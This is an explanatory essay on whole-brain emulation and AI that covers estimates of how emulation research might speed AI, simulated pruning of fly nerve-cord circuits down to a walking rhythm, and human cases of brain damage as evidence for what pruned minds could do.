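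The start-up Flapping Airplanes estimates that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data to learn than current models do, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. A rough calculation shows where such a number might come from. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 150 million by the age of 20, and a model trained on 15 trillion words gets about 100,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything the person has seen and touched, and whatever they inherited through evolution. The model also learns far more facts and languages than any person does. The estimate comes from a company that needs investors to believe in the gap, but even a gap a thousand times smaller would suggest that better learning rules exist.

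Investors seem to agree. In October 2026 Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January value, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The company is considering new training objectives and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. Neither requires a brain emulation. Another start-up, Flourish, draws more directly on the brain. It has reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. One of its neuroscientists has described collecting brain data at several scales to discover the brain's core algorithm.

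### Why partial results might mainly help AI

Some writers on AI risk think that research towards emulation would mostly speed up AI. An emulation of a person needs good cell models, a complete scan, rules for plasticity and a great deal of slow chemistry, and these will not all be ready at the same time. A team might work out how synapses in the cortex change years before anyone can scan a whole human brain. If Byrnes is right that learning algorithms are enough, AI companies could use that rule immediately, because they would not need anyone's memories.

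A learning rule should be much easier to extract from the brain than what a particular person has learned. Researchers could study the rule in small pieces of tissue from many brains, since it would probably be much the same in each. To recover what a person has learned, they would have to read nearly all the synapses in that person's brain.

Copying without understanding, as Hanson proposes, would not necessarily avoid the problem. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and an AI company might train that piece on new data without knowing how it works. The team could try to keep its methods secret, but that would be hard in a project that takes many people many years. The team would also be tempted to fill gaps in its knowledge with machine learning, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. The result might behave like a person for half a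 minute and then stop doing so, because its learning rule was not a human one. It could still be a useful AI even though it failed as an emulation.

A frozen emulation has no learning rule to extract, so it would reveal less but might also offer little that a language model does not. Byrnes also makes an exception for connectomes. He thinks they would mainly help us understand the brain's innate drives, which depend on many small, specialised groups of neurons, and would help much less with the cortex's learning rule, which other laboratories already study in small samples.

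People who make this argument expect more capable AI to endanger humanity, so they conclude that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that partial results would reach AI companies. AI has so far taken little from neuroscience, which might seem to be evidence that partial results would not reach them. The usual reply is that neuroscience has not yet discovered enough to be worth taking. That is plausible, so we can learn little from the record about what would happen if somebody came close to a human emulation.

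### The estimate of a day

The post on emulation and the AI transition also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would make general AI arrive about a day sooner. The calculation is in one of the appendices that Claude mostly wrote, and it is simple enough to check.

Suppose that general AI is $T$ years away, that neuroscience accounts for a share $F$ of the progress towards it, and that the world spends $S$ a year on the relevant kind of neuroscience. All the neuroscience done in that time then brings AI forward by about $FT$ years. A single investment $K$ is a fraction $K/(ST)$ of the total spending, so it brings AI forward by

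$$\Delta = FT \times \frac{K}{ST} = \frac{FK}{S}$$

years, and $T$ cancels out. The central estimate sets $F$ at 3 per cent and $K/S$ at 7 per cent, which gives 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The figure of 3 per cent comes partly from the list of 20 advances. The post puts neuroscience's contribution at 20 per cent over the whole history, counted generously, and at close to nothing in the last five years. It also argues that AI companies, which spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research, would have moved tens of billions into neuroscience if it were a much better investment. This assumes that companies under pressure to release products are good judges of basic research, which the post describes as questionable.

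The spending figure is uncertain too. The 7 per cent implies the world spends about $1.4 billion a year on relevant neuroscience, but the same appendix elsewhere gives $2 billion to $4 billion. Using $3 billion would roughly halve the answer. Errors of this size hardly matter, since half a day and two days are both negligible.

The most important assumption is that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI exactly as much as the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. People who worry about partial results deny this, because an emulation project would deliberately look for the rules by which brains learn. The post includes a scenario with a 20 per cent chance per decade of an insight that advances AI by five years. That raises $F$ to 10 per cent and the answer to between two and three days, but it still gives the project only an average share of the credit. If the project itself had a 1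 per cent chance of finding such an insight, the expected gain would be about 18 days, though nobody knows whether 1 per cent is too high or too low.

The one-day figure is also an average, probably of no effect in most cases and a large effect in a few. $100 million would pay for only a small part of the work towards a human emulation, so the estimate does not cover a project that nearly succeeds. By the same formula, Flourish's $500 million would bring general AI forward by about four days.

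## Simulated fly circuits cut down to a single task

A brain emulation might be useful even if AI developers learned nothing from it, because an employer could prune it to do one job. Researchers have deleted almost all of a simulated fly nerve cord while keeping a rhythm like the one that drives a walking fly's legs. This is the most direct test of pruning a brain model so far.

### Deleting neurons until the rhythm stops

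Many animals can walk without input from the brain because a circuit in the spinal cord or its equivalent, called a central pattern generator, produces the rhythm. Until recently, biologists did not know which cells formed the walking circuit in any animal. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for it in a connectome of a male fly's nerve cord. Their model of the part that controls the front legs has 4,604 neurons: 1,318 descending neurons from the brain, 144 motor neurons for the legs, and 3,142 neurons that connect to those motor neurons.

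Unlike Shiu's brain model, this one tracks each neuron's firing rate and not its individual spikes. The rate $r_i$ of neuron $i$ changes as

$$\tau_i \frac{dr_i}{dt} = f_i\Big(I_i + b\sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j\Big) - r_i$$

where $I_i$ is stimulation from outside, $w_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ (negative if $j$ is inhibitory), and $b$ scales all synapses equally. The function $f_i$ stays at zero until the input passes a threshold, then rises and levels off at a maximum rate. The constant $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the neuron responds. Nobody has measured these properties for every cell, so the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges and ran the model many times with different draws.

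They did not train the model, and they read the rhythm directly from its motor neurons, so the rhythm cannot come from a trained decoder. A trained decoder did produce the walking in the worm-and-fly model that Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) describe in *The digital sphinx*.

The researchers first stimulated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time. They scored how regularly the motor neurons' activity repeated, from 0 for no rhythm to 1 for a perfect one, and only 37 of the 933 averaged more than 0.5. Among the best was DNg100, which other biologists had already used to make headless flies walk. The researchers then pruned the network while stimulating the left DNg100:

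1. Draw one set of cell properties and keep it fixed.
2. Run the model for one simulated second with a steady input to DNg100, and delete every neuron that stays silent.
3. Pick one of the remaining neurons at random, favouring those that fire least, then silence it and run the model again.
4. If the rhythm score is still at least 0.5, delete that neuron permanently, along with any others that have fallen silent. Otherwise put it back.
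5. Repeat until deleting any remaining neuron would bring the score below 0.5.

The procedure never deletes motor neurons. Pugliese and colleagues ran it 1,024 times, and 636 runs ended with the same three interneurons (neurons that link other neurons). E1 and E2 are excitatory, and I1 is inhibitory. Together with DNg100 and the motor neurons, they form a circuit of 148 neurons, about 3 per cent of the model. It is a sufficient circuit, meaning that it still produces the behaviour in the model after all the other neurons have been removed.

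Another 102 runs ended with E1, E2 and a different inhibitory neuron, I2. With a connectome from a female fly, the most common result had four interneurons, including E1, E2 and I2. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) have since published a peer-reviewed version of the work in *Nature*, titled *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*.

### A loop simple enough to explain

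The three interneurons form a loop. DNg100 excites E1 through 187 synapses, and E1 excites E2 through 539. E2 then excites I1, which strongly inhibits both E1 and E2. I1 receives no input from DNg100, so it falls silent soon after the other two do, and DNg100 can start the cycle again. E1 and E2 also contact motor neurons and are active at slightly different times, so they move different muscles at different moments.

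Pruning by trial and error therefore led to some reverse engineering too. DNg100 contacts more than 1,400 cells in the nerve cord, so picking out these three by tracing the wiring would have been very hard.

But the pruning test partly determined the result. The researchers note that the smallest circuit that can produce a rhythm has two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron, if the neurons are simple and do not excite themselves. A search for the smallest rhythmic circuit was likely to find a similar one if the nerve cord contained it. An engineer who wanted only a rhythm could have designed such a circuit without studying a fly.

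Two findings are more informative. Many runs ended with the same cells, and E1 and E2 also matter in the full model, where silencing either one abolished the rhythm. Silencing I1 there did not, because other inhibitory neurons compensated for its loss.

It is less certain whether real flies use this loop. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes a second study, by Salil Bidaye of the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience and his colleagues. They started from experiments on headless flies, traced the connections of the neurons that make them walk, and proposed a circuit of five neurons, only one of which belongs to the three-neuron loop. Ronald Calabrese of Emory University, who took part in neither study, pointed out that Bidaye's group may have missed cells because it traced only direct connections from the descending neurons.

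For pruning, the disagreement matters less, since an engineer needs only a circuit that works in the model.

### What the small circuit lost

In the full model, stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the rhythm faster. Pugliese and colleagues confirmed this by using light to activate DNg100 in living, headless flies on a floating ball. The flies took more steps per second at the brightest setting than at the dimmest. The pruned circuit kept a rhythm about as regular as the full model's, but stronger stimulation no longer made it faster.

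The pruning procedure checked only whether a rhythm survived at one strength of input, so nothing in it protected the control of speed.

Some of the small circuit's flaws were present before pruning. The full model did not coordinate the left and right legs either, and some muscles that real flies probably use in walking stayed inactive or moved without a rhythm. Bidaye told The Transmitter that the model is therefore "not the whole story". In *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, his group reports that commands from the brain and signals from the legs' contact with the ground are critical for coordinating the joints within a single leg.

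### Writing down what counts as enough

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, a preprint of November 2026 that has not been through peer review, took the same walking model and asked more precisely how many neurons a task needs. Let $z_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. Deleting a neuron removes all its connections:

$$W^{(z)}_{ij} = z_i\, W_{ij}\, z_j$$

Pruning must not remove the neurons that carry the task's input and output. In the walking model, this protected interface consists of DNg100, which receives the input, and the 144 motor neurons, which produce the output. Without this protection, a search could score well by deleting part of the task, for example the motor neurons whose activity is poorly timed.

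Mahdavi and colleagues then distinguish adequacy from fidelity. A run is adequate if the rhythm score reaches 0.5, the simulation remains stable and the motor neurons respond. Fidelity is how closely the motor pattern matches the intact model's in frequency, timing, strength and which neurons are active. A circuit can be adequate but have poor fidelity, and they give the loss of speed control as an example. They did not measure that loss themselves because they tested the walking circuit with only one kind of stimulus.

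If $q_0$ is the intact model's rhythm score and $q_z$ the pruned model's, the damage is

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; q_0 - q_z)\big]$$

averaged over random draws of the cell properties. Draws in which the intact model has no proper rhythm do not count. The smallest-set problem is then

$$\min_z \sum_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(z) \le \epsilon, \quad p_{\text{fail}}(z) \le \rho, \quad z_i = 1 \text{ for protected neurons}$$

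Here the tolerance $\epsilon$ is the highest average damage the user will accept, and $\rho$ is the largest acceptable share of inadequate runs. The second limit is necessary because a good average can hide occasional complete failures. The researchers set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 and $\rho$ to 0.2 for the walking circuit.

Nobody can try every subset, so the answer is always the smallest circuit found so far. The researchers "certify" a candidate by testing it on draws that the search never used. This is a statistical check, not a proof. A circuit that passes all 32 draws, for example, could still have a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent.

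### How the walking circuit fared

The table gives the results for several sets of interneurons, each added to the 145 protected neurons.

| Interneurons kept | Total neurons | Average damage | Adequate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| E1 and E2 | 147 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and I1 | 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and I2 | 148 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| E1, E2, I1 and I2 | 149 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

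The 148-neuron circuit is well within the tolerance of 0.05. Deleting any one of its three interneurons destroys the rhythm, and so does replacing any of them with the matching neuron from the other side of the body. Adding 73 random neurons makes hardly any difference.

I1 is therefore necessary in the small circuit but not in the full model, because pruning has removed the neurons that could replace it. The small circuit is also less reliable than you would expect from its average. On the worst of the 32 draws its damage was 0.332, compared with 0.004 after the researchers added I2. The extra neuron would probably be worth including in a circuit meant for practical work.

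The tolerance also affects which neurons count as necessary. With I2 in place of I1, the circuit fails at a tolerance of 0.05 but passes at 0.10.

Mahdavi and colleagues used the same simulator and rhythm score that had produced the three-neuron circuit, so these results are not independent evidence for it. They also did not test all of the nearly 15 billion ways to choose three interneurons from the 4,459 unprotected neurons, and a different three might work as well.

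The search took surprisingly little computation. One method first tries to delete all the unprotected neurons at once. If that fails, it splits them into groups, tries to delete each group, and then splits the groups it could not delete. In five of seven attempts, it cut the model to 148 neurons after testing fewer than 100 candidate circuits. The other two attempts stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons. The huge number of possible deletions therefore need not prevent pruning when nearly all the neurons are irrelevant to the task, though an engineer would have to run such a search several times.

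### Neurons that matter only together

Deletion becomes harder when neurons can replace one another. Mahdavi and colleagues measure this by comparing the damage from deleting two neurons together with the damage from deleting each alone. If $A$ is the set of neurons already deleted, let $D_A$ be the damage at that point, $D_{Ai}$ and $D_{Aj}$ the damage after neuron $i$ or neuron $j$ goes as well, and $D_{Aij}$ the damage after both go. The interaction between the two neurons is

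$$\gamma = (D_A + D_{Aij}) - (D_{Ai} + D_{Aj})$$

The two inhibitory neurons provide an example. Start with the 149-neuron circuit, so that $A$ contains the other 4,455 neurons, and set the tolerance at 0.10. The damage at the start is 0.0004. Deleting I2 alone raises it to 0.017 and deleting I1 alone raises it to 0.078, so either neuron can go. Deleting both raises it to 0.912:

$$\gamma = 0.0004 + 0.912 - 0.078 - 0.017 \approx 0.82$$

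If the two neurons had contributed independently, losing both would have caused damage of only about 0.09. The large positive number shows that each neuron compensated for the loss of the other.

The interaction can also be negative. For E1 and E2 in the full model it is about −0.89, because losing either one already destroys the rhythm and losing the other does little further harm. The researchers tried 24 random pairs from elsewhere in the network, and all had an interaction of exactly zero. There are almost 10 million possible pairs of unprotected neurons, so random testing would be a very slow way to find the few that matter.

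Even a complete list of pairs could miss redundancy among three or more neurons. Suppose any one of three inhibitory neurons can sustain the rhythm. Deleting one or two of them does no damage, so every pair of them scores zero in the intact model. But after an engineer deletes one, the remaining pair scores about 0.9. A deletion that looks harmless can therefore make later ones damaging, so the engineer has to repeat the tests as the circuit shrinks.

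### Other tasks and the whole nervous system

Mahdavi and colleagues also changed the task while keeping the model and input the same. The original task requires the active motor neurons to have a good average rhythm. The alternative requires the proportion of motor neurons that oscillate individually to be at least half that in the intact model. Their search kept ten unprotected neurons for the first task and four for the second. Three of the 11 different neurons appeared in both sets.

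They conclude that the two tasks need largely different neurons, but the evidence is weak. E1, E2 and I1 are enough for the first task at the same tolerance, so a set of ten must include neurons the task does not need. The second task is also very easy, since roughly one oscillating motor neuron satisfies it.

Pugliese and colleagues had made a more convincing comparison by pruning the model while stimulating a different command neuron, DNb08. This descending neuron makes headless flies wave their legs, much as insects do when they search for a foothold. The most common result had five interneurons: E1, E2, I2 and two others. The circuits for the two movements seem to share a core but differ in their other neurons. If human skills overlapped in this way, an emulation pruned for one job might keep much of what it needed for a related one.

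Pruning worked less well on a connectome of a male fly's entire nervous system, with 176,422 neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues stimulated all 17,937 sensory neurons at once and measured how closely the response of the 815 motor neurons matched the intact model's. This test barely resembles a specialised task or even a recognisable behaviour. At a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest circuit they could certify had 113,578 neurons, or 64 per cent of the total.

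A far smaller circuit, made up of the protected sensory and motor neurons plus 93 others, passed only at a tolerance of 0.5. Its average damage was 0.46, a loss of nearly half its performance, which few employers would accept in a translator. The tests also could not rule out a failure rate as high as 39 per cent. The 93 neurons do contribute to performance, since the protected neurons alone had damage of 0.75 and failed every run.

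The choice of protected neurons can make pruning look more successful than it is. In another model, which had 2,488 nerve-cord neurons, the search deleted every unprotected neuron and still met a tolerance of about 0.05. The 72 protected neurons could reproduce 95 per cent of the response by themselves, so the search had not discovered a small circuit. Similarly, an engineer who protected all the language areas of an emulated translator might be able to delete much of the rest of the brain without learning how much of the language areas translation needs.

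### A steady rhythm and a changing job

Walking to a constant command is an unusually easy task to prune for. The input never changes, one number measures success, and the circuit needs no memory beyond the last fraction of a second. The pruning procedure starts by deleting every neuron that is silent for one second. In an emulated translator, who constantly faces new sentences and has to remember how a document began, one second of activity could not show which neurons will matter next week.

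These fly models also cannot learn. When the researchers deleted a neuron, the others could compensate only through the connections they already had. With plasticity, the remaining neurons might gradually take over some of the deleted neuron's work, so that a smaller circuit would be enough, or their connections might change in ways that make the circuit worse at the task.

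## What people can and cannot do with parts of the brain missing

Unlike the simulated flies, a living brain can change its connections after losing neurons. Injury, surgery and rare malformations have left many people without large parts of the brain, and they are the only evidence of what a human mind can do in that condition. Some of them manage far better than one would expect, but most of those lost the tissue early in life. Pruning an emulation of a trained adult would be closer to adult brain damage.

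### Living with one hemisphere

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove one cerebral hemisphere or cut its connections with the rest of the brain, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. The patient keeps the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the cerebellum. Pulsifer and colleagues tested 71 children who had the operation at an average age of 7.2 and found little change in their cognitive performance, according to *Hemihydranencephaly*, a report on a patient born with only one hemisphere.

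These children could be impaired even if surgery changed little, because the disease had often harmed them beforehand. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes 23 patients, six of whom had severe cognitive impairment at their last check-up. The other 17 could attend an ordinary school or one adapted to their physical disability, and two of them finished university and have driving licences. The surgeons had no formal test scores to compare.

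Some patients need the operation because of Rasmussen's encephalitis, a disease that gradually destroys one hemisphere. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen’s encephalitis* reviews a study of 44 such patients, in which cognitive function stayed stable in 64 per cent. In a smaller series of six patients, language moved to the remaining hemisphere and all six reached a verbal IQ above 70. The review counts that as normal, although about 98 per cent of people score above 70.

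Employment figures are less encouraging. *Epilepsy and Employment in Europe* cites a study that followed people for more than ten years after childhood epilepsy surgery. It found that 76 per cent of those who had surgery on one lobe of the brain had jobs, compared with 10 per cent of those who had surgery on several. People who have larger operations usually have worse disease, so the missing tissue probably explains only part of this gap.

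The two graduates show that one hemisphere can support general intelligence if it takes over early enough. Their cases are weaker evidence for pruning, because each was left with a smaller general-purpose brain, not a specialised one. If the right hemisphere takes over language, spatial skills sometimes suffer, apparently because the two compete for the same tissue. Neurologists call this the crowding effect.

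Hemispherectomy in adults may be no better a guide, because most of these adults had been ill since childhood. *Modified hemispherectomy for infantile hemiparesis and epilepsy* describes 43 patients aged 7 to 22, all paralysed on one side since infancy. *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* explains that surgeons generally reserve the operation for people who have already lost useful movement in one hand. Cognition usually stays stable in these patients because language has developed in the other hemisphere.

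The closest case to pruning a healthy adult is E.C., a right-handed man who had his left hemisphere removed at 47 because of a tumour. The psychologist Aaron Smith reported in 1966 that E.C. could at first produce little more than isolated words, curses and short phrases. His understanding of speech was better and improved over the following months, but he never regained normal speech. His right hemisphere could presumably once have learned language as well as a child's can, but by 47 it no longer could.

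### Reasoning without language

Global aphasia is a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, typically after a large stroke in the left hemisphere. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested two people with this condition, S.A. and P.R., in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 of 60 and P.R. named two. Yet both could understand events shown in pictures, a task that activates the language regions in healthy people.

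Some researchers doubt that reasoning survives the loss of language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that researchers who find intact reasoning have mostly tested people who have lost grammar but still understand single words, and so may still talk to themselves silently. This objection applies to S.A. and P.R., who both did well at matching words to pictures. People who cannot produce meaningful speech or match words to pictures do badly on reasoning tests.

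*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews work by Juliana Baldo and colleagues, who also gave stroke patients visual puzzles. Patients with aphasia had particular trouble with puzzles that required working out a relationship rather than matching a pattern by eye. But a stroke large enough to destroy language often damages neighbouring regions too, so solving the puzzles and using language may have depended on different tissue.

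*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* reports a more controlled experiment, which used magnetic pulses to briefly suppress part of Broca's area, a language region, in healthy adults. This impaired reasoning about sentence structure but not logical deduction. The opposite effect, from suppressing a region linked to logic, was too small to be statistically significant. On balance, much reasoning seems possible without the language regions, though it perhaps still requires some trace of language. An engineer who removed these regions from an emulated accountant might keep much of its reasoning but would have trouble giving it instructions.

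### Losing new memories but keeping skills

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus and some surrounding tissue on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known as H.M. until his death, was 27. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years after it, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Brenda Milner, who studied him for decades, asked him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although he did not remember the earlier sessions.

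Molaison's job is even more relevant to pruning. He mounted cigarette lighters on cardboard displays at a rehabilitation centre, but Milner and her colleagues reported in 1968 that he could not describe the work, the building or the route he travelled there every day. The English musician Clive Wearing, who lost his memory to a viral infection in 1985, could still read music, play the piano and conduct a choir.

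These are the best examples of people doing skilled or useful work after losing a major mental ability. But most of the synapses in both men's brains could still change, and Molaison could learn new movements, so neither man was like a frozen emulation. Their work also suited their condition, because assembling a display or playing a piece requires little knowledge of what happened that morning.

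### Parts that were never there

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons. Every well-studied case of a missing cerebellum involves problems with both movement, such as late walking or slurred speech, and thought, such as delayed language or poor results at school. Because it has so many neurons, the cerebellum might still look like an obvious thing to delete from an emulation that never walks. People sometimes support this idea with stories of somebody who was born without one and lived normally, which *Small but Mighty* calls a "neuromyth".

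In 2014 Chinese doctors described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum. She did not speak intelligibly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven. She still had a mild to moderate movement disorder, but she had married and had a child. Her case suggests that when a brain develops without a cerebellum, other parts can do much of the cerebellum's work. It is weak evidence about what would happen if the cerebellum were deleted from an adult brain that had relied on it for decades.

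People can also grow up without the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. *Isolated agenesis of the corpus callosum and normal general intelligence development* describes an eight-year-old boy without one who did well at school and practised taekwondo. When surgeons cut the bundle in adults with epilepsy, the patients usually seem normal in conversation and their IQ changes little. But if a picture is shown only to the right hemisphere, they typically cannot name it, because the information cannot reach the language regions on the left. Most people born without the bundle can name such pictures, because their brains have developed other routes between the hemispheres.

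The patient in *Hemihydranencephaly* had only one hemisphere, so no connections between hemispheres could form after birth. The report argues that such patients show more clearly than surgical patients what a single hemisphere can do. Most known patients with this condition have continued to learn many kinds of task, whichever side was missing. For an engineer, this mainly means that a brain can grow in a different shape, but anyone who starts from a scan of an adult has to work with the shape that already exists.

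### Passing the tests and losing the job

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was in his thirties when surgeons removed a tumour together with damaged tissue from the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. Afterwards he scored well above average on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were good, but he could not keep a job. He needed prompting to get up and go to work, and might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, by size or by relevance to the case. After his employer dismissed him, he lost his savings in a bad business venture. Damasio thought Elliot's main problem was that he had lost the emotional reactions that normally help people choose.

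Elliot's case shows how an emulation could pass a long series of tests and still be a poor worker. In most tests the examiner decides what the task is, when it begins and when the person has finished, but in a job the worker often has to decide these things.

Later studies suggest that the tests were partly at fault. The widely used Wechsler intelligence scale covers much vocabulary and general knowledge, which often survive brain damage. In 1995 the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues compared it with a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems that depend little on prior knowledge. Three patients with frontal damage did much worse on the fluid test than on the Wechsler scale, whereas five patients with damage elsewhere did not. But *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* notes that another group found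 no link between frontal damage and a fluid-style part of the Wechsler scale, so the matter remained controversial.

Better intelligence tests would still miss some impairments. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises one research group's studies of several frontal conditions. The group found that patients did badly on certain standard tests of planning and mental control because their fluid intelligence had fallen. After the researchers allowed for that, the patients did no worse than healthy people. But lower fluid intelligence did not explain the patients' trouble with multitasking, which requires keeping a main goal in mind while working on smaller ones.

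The size of the losses varies too. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* compared patients with frontal lobe damage to healthy people. The patients scored 0.46 standard deviations lower on average on fluid intelligence and 1.30 lower on verbal fluency, tested by having them list as many words as possible. The fluency gap remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, contrary to what the other group usually finds.

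### Lobotomy

Surgeons also damaged frontal lobes deliberately. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation that became known as lobotomy, which cuts fibres between the front of the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. Doctors used it on tens of thousands of psychiatric patients, mainly in the 1940s and early 1950s. A survey of more than 9,000 patients in England and Wales, published in 1961, classed about 41 per cent as recovered or greatly improved and 28 per cent as slightly improved. About a quarter had not changed, 2 per cent were worse and 4 per cent had died.

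These figures probably overstate the operation's benefits. The survey had no comparison group, some patients would have improved anyway, and hospital staff could count a patient as improved for being quieter. Patients' intelligence scores often fell only a little, but relatives said they had become apathetic, tactless or unable to organise their day. Other results were disastrous. Rosemary Kennedy, a sister of John F. Kennedy, had a lobotomy at 23 and could no longer walk or speak properly afterwards. She spent most of the rest of her life in an institution.

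Lobotomy is the closest historical precedent for pruning human brains for a purpose, which was to make patients easier to manage. Surgeons could not see exactly which fibres they were cutting, and they judged the operation mainly by the trait they wanted to change. An engineer working on an emulation could see what to cut, but might easily make the same mistake of judging the result mainly by the intended change.

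### Looking for the seat of intelligence

If general intelligence depended on one region, an engineer could protect that region, or remove it to make a narrow worker. Researchers look for such a region with lesion mapping, which compares the location of patients' brain damage with their test scores.

The best-known candidate is the multiple-demand network, a set of mostly frontal and parietal regions that become active in healthy people during many kinds of difficult task. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, 2010) studied 80 patients and found that fluid intelligence fell with damage to this network. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) studied 241 patients using a broader measure called g, which captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.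 Its results also pointed to a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the white matter that connects them.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, challenged this by testing 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Each took a 12-question version of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. Healthy people got 8.67 questions right on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.07, patients with left frontal damage 7.71, and patients with right frontal damage 6.49. The right frontal patients scored about 0.84 standard deviations below the healthy group, before adjustment for age or education.

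In Cipolotti and colleagues' study, damage to the multiple-demand network made no significant difference to fluid intelligence scores. The correlation between network damage and fluid intelligence was −0.06, compared with −0.65 in Woolgar's smaller group of patients with parietal damage. This does not decisively refute the link, because only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, which makes a difference hard to detect. Damage to one part of the network, in the right frontal lobe, did predict lower scores.

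Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, gave new tests to 247 patients and again found a right frontal network. In one test, patients judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. If Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, for example, it is impossible to tell whether Diane is smarter than Heather. Patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage on these undecidable questions, but not on questions with a definite answer. Many of the researchers had also worked on the 2022 study at the same London hospital, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

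In the largest study, however, lower g was associated with damage around the junction of the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes and in the left hemisphere's white matter. The study, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), estimated g from up to 23 tests in 473 patients whose brain damage began in adulthood.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tests and patients. Many of the tests used to measure g involve words, while Raven's puzzles do not. Cipolotti and colleagues also excluded people with language impairments, who often have damage in the same left-sided regions that Sozer and colleagues identified. Each team may have found the regions that matter most for the kind of test it used.

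Cipolotti and colleagues produced the clearest of these maps, but whether a patient's damage overlapped with their network accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in adjusted scores, even though they had derived the network from the same patients. People with right frontal damage still solved more than half of the puzzles. It therefore seems unlikely that one small region contains general intelligence. The white matter results suggest that connections between regions matter as much as the regions, which would make it harder to extract one part and run it alone.

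### One decision across the mouse brain

Recordings from mice show how widely even a simple decision can spread across the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of 12 laboratories, from 139 mice performing the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct answer and a burst of noise for a wrong one. For long stretches the patch appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, and mice used this to guess better than chance when the patch was invisible.

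Using 699 thin probes, the researchers sampled 279 brain areas and isolated 75,708 individual neurons. They then tested what they could work out about the task from each area's activity. After controlling for other influences, they found that only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to which side the patch was on. About 4 per cent signalled which way the mouse was about to turn, and these were spread through the cortex, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The researchers could read the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 areas with enough data. Activity in nearly every area differed between correct and wrong answers, perhaps largely because mice lick when they get water.

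Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a few brain systems produce the behaviour. This is a strong conclusion to draw from recordings, because a region can carry a signal without influencing the choice. When a mouse prepares to turn the wheel, its brain may send copies of the command to many regions, for example to suppress their response to the resulting sensations. Arousal also changes activity in many regions. The researchers acknowledge that when other teams silenced regions with decision signals, the effect on behaviour was sometimes small. The microprocessor's brightness-tracking transistors were misleading in the same way.

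When healthy people look at pictures of events, their language regions become active, but S.A. and P.R., who have aphasia, could understand such pictures without those regions. An engineer who kept every region that carried a signal about a task might therefore keep almost the entire brain. Silencing regions one at a time would give a shorter list of regions to keep, but it could miss backups like those in the fly's walking circuit.

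### Survivors, selection and recovery

The most famous cases are a biased sample. Doctors are more likely to publish a report about a patient who does surprisingly well than about one who does as badly as expected. Some patients die before anyone can test them. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* says that because of high mortality, data on how people without a cerebellum behave are few and inconsistent. Most people described as lacking a cerebellum also have small remnants of it.

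Group studies can have a similar bias. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* enrolled 34 people who had had surgery to disconnect a hemisphere. It excluded nine because they could not complete the brain scans and three for other reasons. The remaining 22 were probably more able than the original group.

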